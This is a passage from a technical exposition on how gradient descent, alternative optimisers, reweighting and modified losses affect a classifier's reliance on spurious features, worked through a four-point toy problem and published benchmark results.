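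Even the invariant classifier is reliable only while the shapes stay within their training support. In another theorem, Ahuja and colleagues show that if the invariant features can take new values at test time, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. Suppose the true labelling rule has a margin of at least c on every training point and no point's invariant features are longer than Z. Adding any vector of length c/(2Z) or less to the rule's weights changes each margin by at most c/2, so the training labels stay the same. With two or more invariant features, this produces infinitely many rules that fit the data equally well but disagree on a wedge of inputs outside the training data. Any of these rules could be the true one, and an algorithm that picks correctly in one case will be wrong in another.

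## Can a different step size or optimiser get there sooner?

Gradient descent takes 10⁴⁸ steps because its gradients shrink along with the loss. An algorithm that lengthens its steps to compensate can bring r down to 0.01 in about 110 steps. A large fixed step size doesn't work, though, and on the four points it can make the wait far longer.

### Dividing each step by the loss

In the four-point problem with exponential loss, w_inv grows at a rate equal to the loss:

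dw_inv/dt = L

Once the loss is down to a millionth, adding 1 to w_inv takes a training time of more than a million.

Now divide the gradient by the current loss, and call the rescaled time T, so that dT = L dt. The equations become

dw_inv/dT = 1

dw_sp/dT = B tanh(u* − B w_sp)

The first equation gives w_inv = T, and the two equations together trace the same path through weight space as ordinary gradient flow. B w_sp soon settles at u*, so the spurious ratio r falls like u*/T instead of u*/ln t. For p = 0.9, u* is 1.10 and r reaches 0.01 at T ≈ 110. Finite steps behave the same way. With B = 1 and a rescaled step of 1, w_sp goes from 0 to 0.80, 1.09 and 1.10 and stays there, while w_inv grows by exactly 1 per step.

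Nothing about the route has changed. The ordinary step size is now 1/L, which is 1 at the start and about 4 × 10⁴⁷ at the end, so the steps still add up to a training time of roughly 10⁴⁸. On this path the loss determines the ratio. Once w_sp has settled, L = 2√(p(1 − p)) e^(−w_inv), which for p = 0.9 gives

r ≈ 1.10 / ln(0.6/L)

Someone who stops at a loss of one millionth gets r = 0.083 with either algorithm, and r = 0.01 requires a loss of about 10⁻⁴⁸. (Single-precision arithmetic rounds such a number to zero. A program therefore has to compute the ratio ∇L/L directly, as an average of the points weighted by their shares of the loss.)

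Such long steps are safe because the loss surface flattens as the loss falls. Gradient descent is normally stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature. For the four points, the second derivative of the exponential loss is L in the w_inv direction and B²L in the w_sp direction, so the largest safe step grows like 1/L. A strong background still limits the step size, because near u* a rescaled step of size η multiplies the error in w_sp by 1 − ηB². If η exceeds 2/B², w_sp oscillates more and more widely.

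Axiotis and Sviridenko (2023), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data*, prove the corresponding property of logistic loss, that its curvature is at most a fixed multiple of the loss. Their theorem is about how fast the loss falls, but they also reran the toy example of Soudry and colleagues with steps inversely proportional to the loss. The distance to the maximum-margin direction shrank exponentially faster than with fixed steps.

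### How fast the margin can grow

Several papers improved the rate for general separable data. Nacson and colleagues divided the gradient of the exponential loss by the loss itself and used a step size of 1/√k at step k. With this method, the margin falls short of its maximum by at most order log k/√k, compared with order 1/log k for a fixed step size.

In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky kept the rescaled step at 1, which improves the rate to log n/k for n training points. Their analysis looks at what each step adds to the weights, namely

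Σ q_i z_i, with q_i proportional to e^(−m_i) and Σ q_i = 1

This is an average of the label-multiplied points, weighted by the shares q_i. The shortest such average lies in the maximum-margin direction, and its length is the maximum margin γ. Gradient descent keeps adjusting the shares so that the average approaches the shortest one.

In the four-point problem, the average is (1, (2q − 1)B), where q is the majority's total share. Within a few steps, q falls from 0.9 to almost exactly 0.5, and later steps have practically no background part. But the background part of the first steps stays in the weights, and its share shrinks only as the weights grow.

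Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, therefore made the total grow faster. They applied Nesterov's acceleration, a standard way to speed up gradient methods, to the search for the shortest average. In terms of the weights, this becomes a form of momentum in which later steps are longer. The margin's shortfall after k steps is at most

4(1 + ln n)(1 + 2 ln(k + 1)) / (γ(k + 1)²)

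In the four-point problem, the same algorithm gives w_inv = (k² + 3k)/4, so r falls like 1/k². The table compares the methods for p = 0.9 and B = 1.

| Method | Shortfall of the margin after k steps | Steps to r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent, step size 1 | 1/log k | about 10⁴⁸ |
| Loss-normalised, rescaled step 1/√k | log k/√k | about 3,100 |
| Loss-normalised, rescaled step 1 | log n/k | 110 |
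| Loss-normalised with momentum | log n · log k/k² | 20 |

(The theorems assume inputs of length at most 1. For these points that means halving the rescaled step, which raises the last two entries to 220 and 29.)

These are bounds on the margin, but they also control the direction. Suppose that a unit-length classifier v has its closest point at distance γ − δ. Since ŵ = Σ α_i z_i and the α_i add up to 1/γ²,

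v · ŵ = Σ α_i (v · z_i) ≥ (γ − δ)/γ²

Dividing by ‖ŵ‖ = 1/γ shows that the cosine of the angle between v and ŵ is at least 1 − δ/γ. A classifier whose margin falls short of the maximum by a small δ is therefore close to the maximum-margin direction, at a distance of at most √(2δ/γ).

For a rescaled step of 1 and exponential loss, Ji and Telgarsky also bound the direction itself, at the better rate of (log n)/k for almost every dataset. They prove this rate is tight using a dataset with one point at (0.1, 0) and n − 1 copies of a point at (0.2, 0.2). The maximum-margin direction is the first axis, but the copies raise the second weight to at least ln(n/2), and the single point can't lower it because its second coordinate is zero.

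Ji and Telgarsky say that people rarely use such aggressive steps, and that it is unclear whether they would carry over to deep learning. Their guarantee for logistic loss starts only after (256 ln n)²/γ² steps, which is at least 3 million for a thousand points, although this is probably pessimistic. Nacson and colleagues tried normalised steps on a two-layer network for handwritten digits, and the test error was 1.4% instead of 1.91%. But the test data had no spurious feature whose correlation changes.

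### Large constant steps

A simpler idea is to keep the step size constant but make it very large. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that with logistic loss, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction for any constant step size, even one so large that the loss goes up and down at first. The support vectors must span the data and have positive coefficients α_i. After k steps of size η, the component of the weights along the maximum-margin direction is at least

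(ln k + ln(ηγ²/2)) / γ

The remaining component stays bounded, and its limit minimises the exponential loss on the support vectors after their components along the maximum-margin direction are removed. For the four points, this limit again gives B w_sp = u*, so the weight on the background converges to the same value for every step size.

The step size matters only through its logarithm, so once training is stable, a step a million times larger adds ln 10⁶ ≈ 14 to w_inv. With p = 0.9, B = 1 and a billion steps, raising the step size from 10⁻⁶ to 1 lowers r from 0.17 to 0.054.

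Going much further backfires, because the first step points in the wrong direction and a large step size makes it enormous. Take η = 1,000. From zero weights, the first step on the logistic loss is

(η/2) (1, 2p − 1) = (500, 400)

After a single step, the majority margin is 900 and the minority margin is 100. The average loss is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, but r is 0.8 and the gradient is almost zero. To bring r down to 0.01, the minority margin m must rise to about 882. Each further step adds only about 200 to e^m, so this takes around 10³⁸¹ steps, compared with 10⁴⁸ for a step size of 1. The theorem of Wu and colleagues still holds, but its constants can grow exponentially with the step size.

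With a stronger background (B = 2) and a very large η, the first step leaves the minority with a margin of −1.1η. After that, only the minority contributes to the gradient, and each step adds 0.5η to its margin. After four steps in total, the minority margin is 0.4η and every point is on the correct side, so the gradient vanishes and r stays at 0.5.

Exponential loss is even worse, because gradient descent can diverge. Wu and colleagues show this for the points (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), both labelled +1. After rescaling, this is the four-point problem with p = 0.5 and B = 1/γ. If γ is below 1/4, the step size is at least 4 and the weights start in a suitable range, the loss goes to infinity and the background weight changes sign at every step. Logistic loss avoids this because the pull of a misclassified point never exceeds 1.

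### Fast loss, frozen direction

Several papers from 2026 show how quickly gradient descent with a large constant step size η can reduce the logistic loss. They divide training into an unstable phase, in which the loss may rise and fall, and a stable phase, in which it only falls. Earlier work had shown that the unstable phase lasts at most a constant multiple of η steps. Someone planning to run k steps could therefore choose η proportional to k and get a loss of order 1/k², up to logarithmic factors.

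Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, improve this for two-dimensional data. If η is large enough, the loss drops to 1/(8η) within a number of steps of order

n/γ + log(1/γ)/γ²

which doesn't depend on η. From then on, the loss is at most of order 1/(ηγ²j) after j more steps. The region of low loss is a wedge around the maximum-margin direction, and gradient descent can stay out of it for long only by jumping across. Each jump increases the component along that direction by a factor of at least 1 + γ², so there can't be many. Crawshaw and Liu conjectured that the time would be independent of η in higher dimensions too.

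Two papers from October 2026 deal with those dimensions. In *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Gong and Li (2026) prove that, for a small enough target loss ε, gradient descent with a step size of 1/ε reaches the target in at most a constant times a fixed power of ln(1/ε) steps. The power depends only on the margin and the rank of the data (the number of dimensions the points span).

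Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disprove the conjecture. For a fixed number n of points in d dimensions and a small enough margin, the worst-case length of the unstable phase grows like

(log η)^min(n − 2, d − 2)

This is independent of η for two-dimensional data, as Crawshaw and Liu had found, but it depends on η when there are at least three points and three dimensions. In the worst cases, points that have almost no influence on the current step repeatedly become important again later.

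The main theorems in these three papers bound the loss or the time until it falls steadily, not the direction. A very small loss implies only that every training point is on the correct side, which in the four-point problem means that r is below 1. Gong and Li's theorem includes a case where the loss is below 1/η after one step, if γ is at least 1/√2 and η is at least 64n². The four points with B = 1, rescaled to length 1, have γ = 1/√2 exactly. For 20 pictures, the fewest that give these proportions with p = 0.9, a step size of 25,600 therefore meets the theorem's conditions, but that first step leaves r at 2p − 1 = 0.8.

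Taking the large steps late helps. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (Kale, Marion and colleagues, 2026) fixes a growing schedule of step sizes in advance, using only the margin γ and the starting point. Let S be γ² times the sum of all step sizes so far. After a short initial phase, the next step size is S/(2 ln² S), a slowly shrinking fraction of that sum. The loss never rises, and Kale and colleagues prove that it falls almost exponentially. Their main result is again about the loss, but with these steps gradient descent also follows the gradient-flow path closely. On the four points, w_inv grows like the cube root of the number of steps, and r reaches 0.01 after roughly 1.8 million steps. That is slow compared with 110 steps, but this schedule doesn't require measuring the loss.

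### Adam and sign-based methods

Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, comes close to loss normalisation, though it wasn't designed for it. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. If all gradients shrink by a factor of a thousand, the steps eventually return to their old length. Sign descent is a similar but simpler method that moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

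Methods such as Adam treat each weight separately, so they maximise a different margin from gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam, when it uses all the data at each step, maximises the *ℓ∞-margin*: the smallest margin divided by the largest absolute weight, rather than by the length of the weight vector (the ℓ2-margin). The theorem covers logistic and exponential loss with a step size that shrinks towards zero, for a version of Adam without the small stability constant usually added to the denominator. If the step size at step k is k^(−a), the best guarantee comes at a = 2/3, where the shortfall from the maximum margin is at most of order log k/k^(1/3). At a = 1, the guarantee weakens to order 1/log k.

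For the four points, maximising either margin gives the invariant classifier. The smallest margin is w_inv − B|w_sp|. If neither weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, its maximum is 1, reached only at w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0. Once w_inv is the larger weight, the ℓ∞-margin is exactly 1 − r for positive w_sp, so a bound on how far it falls below 1 is also a bound on r.

However, sign descent starts out worse than gradient descent. From zero weights, it raises w_sp as fast as w_inv while B w_sp is below u*, so r equals B at first, even if p is only slightly above 0.5. With B = 1, the minority lies exactly on the decision boundary until both weights reach u*. After that, w_sp hovers around u* while w_inv keeps growing by the step size at each step. With p = 0.9 and a step size of 0.001, r reaches 0.01 after about 110,000 steps.

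The stability constant prevents real Adam from keeping up this pace. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that once the gradients are small compared with the constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent and converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier. They leave the constant out because people seldom train for that long. For the four points, though, it would matter. The usual constant of 10⁻⁸ outweighs the square root it is added to once the loss falls to about 10⁻⁸, when w_inv is about 18 and r about 0.06. At a step size of 0.001, Adam gets there in some 18,000 steps, compared with 10¹¹ for gradient descent. From then on it acts like gradient descent with a step size of 0.001/10⁻⁸ = 100,000, and still needs about 10⁴³ more steps to reach r = 0.01.

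*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam's bias towards the ℓ∞-margin can disappear when it processes one example at a time. On some datasets it provably converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier instead, and in general its limit depends on the data. Signum, a version of sign descent with momentum, maximises the ℓ∞-margin for any batch size.

On other data, whether the limit is invariant can depend on the choice of margin. Rotating the inputs changes the ℓ∞-margin but not the ℓ2-margin. If both features of the four points with B = 0.5 are rotated by 30 degrees, gradient descent still converges to the invariant classifier. The classifier with the largest ℓ∞-margin instead gives the two rotated inputs equal weight, so |r| stays at about 0.13 however long training lasts.

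The ℓ∞ maximum-margin classifier relies more on background cues than the ℓ2 one does, and many weak cues widen this gap. Suppose that the shape feature is x_inv = y and that 100 background cues, each equal to 0.1y, always agree with the label in training. The ℓ2 classifier weights each feature in proportion to its size. If the shape has weight 1, each cue has weight 0.1, and the cues together contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the margin, the same as the shape. The ℓ∞-margin limits only the largest weight, so the classifier that maximises it gives every feature the same weight, and the cues contribute ten times as much as the shape.

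## Can a different loss or a rebalanced dataset remove the delay?

In the four-point problem, either one can remove the delay. If both groups have equal weight in the loss, there is no statistical skew, and gradient descent never learns to use the background. A penalty on the variance of the classifier's output also brings w_sp to zero, and it doesn't require knowing which points are in the minority. But both remedies can fail when shape separates one group more easily than the other.

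### Equal weights for both groups

*Importance weighting* multiplies each point's loss by a fixed number. With p = 0.9, a weight of 9 on every minority point gives the two groups the same total weight. The equations of gradient flow then become those for p = 0.5, so if w_sp starts at zero, it stays there. Discarding eight of every nine majority points has the same effect here.

Equal weights also remove a reliance on the background that already exists. Suppose that ordinary training with B = 1 has run until t = 100, when r is 0.26, and then switches to equal weights. From then on e^M and e^m both grow at rate 1, starting from 181 and 21, so after a further time τ

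w_sp = ½ ln((181 + τ)/(21 + τ))

This falls roughly like 80/τ, and r reaches 0.01 at τ ≈ 1,040, compared with 10⁴⁸ for ordinary training. (Retraining only the last layer of a network on balanced data is a similar idea.)

The balance doesn't have to be exact. If the majority keeps 55% of the total weight, w_sp approaches 0.10 instead of 1.10, and r reaches 0.01 at t ≈ 23,000.

### Why importance weights fade

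Under exponential loss, an importance weight q is the same as a fixed handicap in the margin:

q e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln q))

A weight of 9 makes a minority point contribute to the gradient as if its margin were lower by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The statistical skew would otherwise create exactly this gap between the groups, which is why the weight works so well on the four points. But the difference stays at 2.2 while the margins grow without limit, so it can't affect the final direction. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 9 is equivalent to nine copies of the point, and copies don't change the maximum-margin classifier.

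So importance weights can't correct a geometric skew. In the earlier example where the minority has clearer outlines, with x_inv = ±2 instead of ±1, and B = 1, the maximum-margin classifier has r = 0.5. With equal group weights, the first update is (1.5, 0), which is the invariant direction. After that, the minority's margins grow faster than the majority's, so the majority dominates the gradient and r rises towards 0.5, reaching about 0.43 by t = 10⁶. In ordinary training, r approaches the same limit from above, falling from 0.73 at the start to 0.54 at t = 10⁶. To hold w_sp at zero, the minority's total weight would have to be e^(w_inv) times the majority's, which is 148 times at w_inv = 5 and 22,000 times at w_inv = 10.

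Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that on separable data, importance weights change neither the limit nor the 1/log t form of the bound on the distance to it. They change only a constant in the bound, which includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ) between the support vectors' shares in the maximum-margin solution and the importance weights. For the four points, each group's support vectors have a share of ½, so the divergence is 0.51 for ordinary training with p = 0.9 and zero for equal weights. The bound doesn't show how large the benefit can be, because it shrinks only like 1/log t even when the true distance is zero from the start.

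The effect of class weights also fades in neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect on that number. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, close to the 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point.

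The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade, though. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Importance weights may therefore work well in practice only because training stops early. These experiments weighted whole classes, so they test whether the effect of weighting lasts, but not whether weighting removes a model's reliance on a spurious feature. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect was large at first and then faded.

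Changing the importance weights during training doesn't necessarily help. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group has the highest training loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for linear classifiers with logistic loss, any reweighting scheme whose weights settle at positive values converges to the maximum-margin classifier. The theorem also requires the inputs to be linearly independent, so there must be at least as many features as examples. On the four points, group DRO would correctly upweight the minority. But when the minority has the clearer outlines, the majority has the higher loss at w_sp = 0, so group DRO upweights the majority and pushes the classifier towards relying on the background.

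What should people do instead? Byrd and Lipton suggest discarding examples from the larger class if there is enough data, because this did have a lasting effect on their networks' predictions. Zhai and colleagues suggest more varied data, a better starting point from pretraining, or a different loss. One option is to demand larger margins from smaller groups. Adding a constant to the required margin is no different from an importance weight, so it fades too. Multiplying the requirement does change the limit. In the example with the minority at ±2, demanding a margin of 1 from the majority and 2 from the minority gives

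w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1 and 2w_inv − w_sp ≥ 2

and the shortest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0), the invariant classifier. The right factor here is the ratio between the groups' shape values, which nobody would know in advance.

### A loss that preserves the weights

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading to the exponential tail of the loss. They replace it with a polynomial tail, so that the loss at a large margin m is about 1/m^α for some positive α. With importance weights q_i, gradient descent then converges to the unit-length classifier that separates the data and minimises

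Σ q_i / (distance of point i from the boundary)^α

This limit does depend on the weights. For the four points with B = 1 and α = 1, the majority's distance divided by the minority's is the cube root of the ratio of their total weights. Without reweighting, p = 0.9 gives 9^(1/3) ≈ 2.08, so r converges to 0.35. With equal total weights, r is zero. The choice of weights therefore matters more with a polynomial tail, because the wrong weights make the reliance on the background permanent instead of slowly fading.

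In return, fixed weights can now correct a geometric skew. For example, when the minority is at ±2, giving it four times the majority's total weight makes gradient descent converge to the invariant classifier.

In their own theory, Wang and colleagues study two classes of very different sizes in a space with many more dimensions than examples. If the larger class has τ times as many examples, their proof gives each example of the smaller class a weight of about τ³, not τ. The examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so each one's margin, and its contribution to the classifier, grows roughly like the cube root of its weight. For the two classes to contribute equally in total, each example of the smaller class must contribute about τ times as much, which takes a weight of about τ³. With these weights, the test error can go to zero in cases where the maximum-margin classifier's error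 stays above one eighth.

They also trained networks on 2% of CelebA, with only 33 pictures in the smallest group, and continued past 100% training accuracy. Importance weights had little effect with cross-entropy loss but significantly improved test accuracy with the polynomial loss. Across the datasets they tried, the reweighted polynomial loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. When they stopped training early, cross-entropy with importance weights also did well, and the polynomial loss had a statistically significant advantage only on an unbalanced dataset of cat and dog images.

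### Finding the minority from early mistakes

Equalising the groups requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the training set by using a first model's mistakes:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model from scratch, counting each of these examples several times.

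The four-point problem shows when this can work. With p = 0.9 and B = 2, gradient flow under exponential loss misclassifies exactly the minority points until t ≈ 3.1. If the first model's training stops before then, counting each of its mistakes nine times balances the groups. After that, the model makes no mistakes. With B = 1 it never makes any, although the delay is just as long, so the second model is no better than the first.

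Counting the mistakes too many times makes the classifier rely on the background in the opposite direction. With a factor of 81 instead of 9, B w_sp approaches −1.10. Ordinary training brings it towards 1.10, so the reliance is equally strong in both cases.

Liu and colleagues compared Just Train Twice with ordinary training and with group DRO, which uses a group label for every training example. They tested the methods on bird pictures, celebrity pictures, sentence pairs (MultiNLI), where negation is a misleading sign of contradiction, and online comments (CivilComments), where mentions of particular demographic groups correlate with toxicity. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

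| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

The good scores for group DRO are consistent with Zhai and colleagues' theorems, which assume that training continues indefinitely without strong regularisation. In the experiments that produced those scores, Liu and colleagues tuned every method for performance on the worst group.

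On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, but these made up only 19% of its mistakes. Replacing each misclassified example with a random one from the same group lowered the worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. This suggests that the method works mainly by changing the balance of the groups, as in the four-point calculation, and not by picking out especially useful pictures.

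It still needs some group labels for choosing when to stop the first model and how heavily to weight its mistakes. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training. A validation set of 119 labelled pictures was enough for Waterbirds, but with half as many, the accuracy dropped to 76%.

If the training set has group labels, another option is to balance the data only at the start of training. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a small subset with equal group sizes, then gradually adds the rest of the data. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.7% to 90.0%. In the linear four-point problem, a balanced start gives only partial protection, because w_sp begins to rise again as soon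 as the majority outnumbers the minority. Deng and colleagues argue that in their networks, momentum from the balanced phase keeps strengthening the invariant feature. They also choose the final model by its worst-group validation accuracy, which helps avoid later deterioration.

### Weight decay leaves the margins unequal

*Weight decay* adds a penalty of λ‖w‖² to the loss, which keeps the weights finite. The classifier then reaches its final state in a reasonable time, but for the four points that state still depends on the background.

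With B = 1, ‖w‖² equals (M² + m²)/2, where M and m are again the margins of the majority and the minority. Under exponential loss the objective splits into one part for each group:

[p e^(−M) + (λ/2)M²] + [(1 − p) e^(−m) + (λ/2)m²]

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

M e^M = p/λ and m e^m = (1 − p)/λ

The *Lambert function* W0 solves equations of this kind. For a non-negative x, W0(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential. So M = W0(p/λ) and m = W0((1 − p)/λ), and the majority ends up with the larger margin whenever p is above 0.5. For p = 0.9:

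| Weight decay λ | M | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 3.30 | 1.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 5.16 | 3.39 | 0.21 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 11.29 | 9.28 | 0.10 |

Reducing λ has much the same effect as training for longer, and reaching r = 0.01 would require a λ of about 10⁻⁵⁰. Very strong weight decay is even worse, because it keeps the weights so close to zero that they point in the same direction as after the first update, where r = 0.8.

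Weight decay does help importance weights work, because it stops the margins from outgrowing the handicap of ln q. With equal group weights, M and m are the same for every λ. This fits Byrd and Lipton's experiments, where an L2 penalty (another name for weight decay) restored some of the effect of the class weights, while dropout, which doesn't limit the size of the model's weights, did not.

The penalty makes little difference if it is weak. For wide networks, Zhai and colleagues proved that if regularised training still gets the training loss close to zero, its result is close to that of unregularised training. They illustrated this with a linear model, squared loss and six handwritten digits. With λ = 0.05 in the notation used here, ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same weights. With λ = 5 the weights differed, but none of the three methods fitted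 the training data perfectly any more.

### Penalising the variance of the output

Ahuja and colleagues penalise the classifier's output instead of its weights. Their starting point is the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what is relevant to the label and as little else as possible. One measure of how much else it keeps is the entropy of the output, which is hard to optimise directly. For a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so they use the variance as a substitute and minimise

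L + γ Var(f(x))

If cows and camels are equally common, the average output in the four-point problem is zero, so the variance is just the average squared margin, pM² + (1 − p)m². Under exponential loss the objective becomes

p [e^(−M) + γM²] + (1 − p) [e^(−m) + γm²]

The two brackets contain the same function. Weight decay penalises M² and m² equally, whatever the size of the groups, but here the penalty is weighted by group size, as the loss is, so the correlation p drops out of the solution. Each bracket is smallest when its margin x satisfies x e^x = 1/(2γ). Both margins therefore settle at W0(1/(2γ)), and so w_sp is zero.

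With B = 1 the groups also evolve independently under gradient flow:

dM/dt = 2p (e^(−M) − 2γM)

dm/dt = 2(1 − p) (e^(−m) − 2γm)

The minority follows the same path as the majority at (1 − p)/p times the speed. Because both margins converge to the same finite value, the gap between them eventually closes exponentially fast. With γ = 0.001 and p = 0.9, both margins converge to 4.67, and r reaches 0.01 at t ≈ 1,100. Raising p to 0.99 makes this time about ten times as long, whereas in ordinary training the same change more than squares it.

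Theorem 5 of Ahuja and colleagues gives a guarantee for this case. With the penalty, r is at most ε within a training time of

W0(1/(2γ)) / (2(1 − p)ε)

For p = 0.9, γ = 0.58 and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 2,600. By then r is at most 0.001 with the penalty and at least 0.09 under ERM. Both bounds are conservative. Starting from zero weights, the equations above show that r falls to 0.001 by t ≈ 17 with the penalty, while the exact ratio for ERM at t = 2,600 is 0.15. However, such a strong penalty keeps the margins at only 0.52, so the average loss never falls below 0.6, even though every training point is classified correctly.

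Ahuja and colleagues tested the variance penalty on a set of small linear benchmark problems. In Example 2, a larger variant of the cow-and-camel problem, the penalty reduced ERM's test error from 0.42 to 0.00 with three training environments, and from 0.37 to 0.02 with six. Adding the invariant risk minimisation penalty to the variance penalty also gave an error of 0.00 with three environments, but 0.43 with six.

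The variance penalty helped much less when the invariant features were only partially informative. In Example 3, the error with three environments was 0.49, compared with 0.48 for ERM. In Example 1, a regression problem, the mean squared error fell only from 13.4 to 13.0, whereas a model trained without the spurious correlation reached 10.4. In problems like these, a bottleneck can even favour the spurious feature. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with a label that depends on whether two coin tosses differ, apart from some random errors. If a single spurious bit predicts the label more accurately than the coins do, the bottleneck selects that bit because it is also the simpler representation.

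### Equal margins instead of large ones

Puli and colleagues argue that the preference for large margins is itself the problem. Their theorem concerns the four-point problem with added noise coordinates. It assumes that at most a tenth of the n training points are in the minority, that there are enough noise coordinates relative to the size of the minority, and that the background is strong enough. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the maximum-margin classifier has r above 1 and misclassifies at least half of new minority points.

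This can happen even with fewer coordinates than training points. When the background is strong, a classifier can separate the majority by putting a very small weight on it. It can classify the minority using the sum of the minority points' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. In d dimensions, this sum changes a minority point's margin by an amount proportional to d, but a majority point's margin by only about √d, because the contributions to the majority point's margin mostly cancel. Using the background and the noise together requires a weight vector with a smaller norm than relying on shape does.

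A classifier that gives every training point the same margin can't do this. If there are more points than coordinates and both groups are present, the only linear classifier with a margin of b on every point is the invariant one, with w_inv = b and all other weights zero. It satisfies the margin equation for each point, and because the noise is random, enough of these equations are independent to rule out every other solution.

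Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that are lowest at a finite target margin. One of them, *σ-damping*, replaces the margin m in the logistic loss with

m (1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and T is a constant. This quantity first rises with m and then falls again, so the loss penalises margins that are too large as well as too small. The maximum is 0.278T, at a margin of 1.278T. (The paper gives 0.278T as the target margin, but that is the value after damping.) Since the invariant classifier can put every point exactly at the target, it minimises the loss, and under the conditions above it is the only linear classifier that does. The guarantee is about the minimum, not about whether gradient descent always finds it. In the experiment where an ordinary linear classifier had stayed below 40% test accuracy, the damped loss brought it close to 100%.

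Another of their losses, spectral decoupling, adds λf(x)² to each example's loss. If the average output is zero, this is the same as the variance penalty of Ahuja and colleagues.

On real datasets, Puli and colleagues compared four such losses with ordinary training and Just Train Twice. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for two of the losses, averaged over two runs. The first number in each cell is for settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, and the second is for settings chosen without group labels.

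| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | σ-damping | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% / 57.5% | 75.2% / 53.3% | 79.4% / 70.8% | 81.4% / 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% / 69.1% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 80.5% / 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% / 60.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% | 69.6% / 65.6% | 69.9% / 67.8% |

The improvement over ordinary training is consistent and most useful when there are no group labels. The comparison with Just Train Twice is less certain, because Liu and colleagues reported 86.7% for it on Waterbirds, 15 points more than in this rerun and more than any of the new losses achieved.

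Equal margins are the right goal only if the invariant features can provide them. When there are more coordinates than training points, a classifier can also equalise the margins by memorising noise, and the impossibility theorem of Wald and colleagues covers such classifiers too. Differences in how clear the shapes are cause a separate problem. With the minority at x_inv = ±k and B = 1, the margins are equal when

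w_inv + w_sp = k w_inv − w_sp, so r = (k − 1)/2

For k = 2 this is 0.5, the same as for the maximum-margin classifier. For k = 5 it is 2, twice the maximum-margin value, and a cow on sand with an ordinary outline (x_inv = 1) is misclassified.

The final values of r for p = 0.9 show how much depends on this condition:

| Training method | Groups equally clear (k = 1) | Minority twice as clear (k = 2) |
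|---|---|---|
| Exponential loss | 0, but extremely slowly | 0.5 |
| Exponential loss, equal group weights | 0 from the start | 0.5 |
| Exponential loss, weight decay of 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Polynomial tail (α = 1) | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Polynomial tail, equal group weights | 0 | 0.25 |
| Exponential loss, variance penalty | 0 | 0.5 |

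## How does a spurious feature delay the invariant one in a neural network?

In the four-point problem, the shape is an input, and training only has to choose its weight. A neural network that starts from pixels has to build a shape feature in its hidden layers, and it may build a background feature much sooner. The background then gives most training pictures a large margin, so those pictures contribute little to the gradient that would build the shape feature. The network can therefore be slow to learn the invariant feature, and the logarithmically slow convergence of the linear case begins only after that.

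Most of the theory concerns *two-layer networks*:

f(x) = Σ a_j σ(w_j · x)

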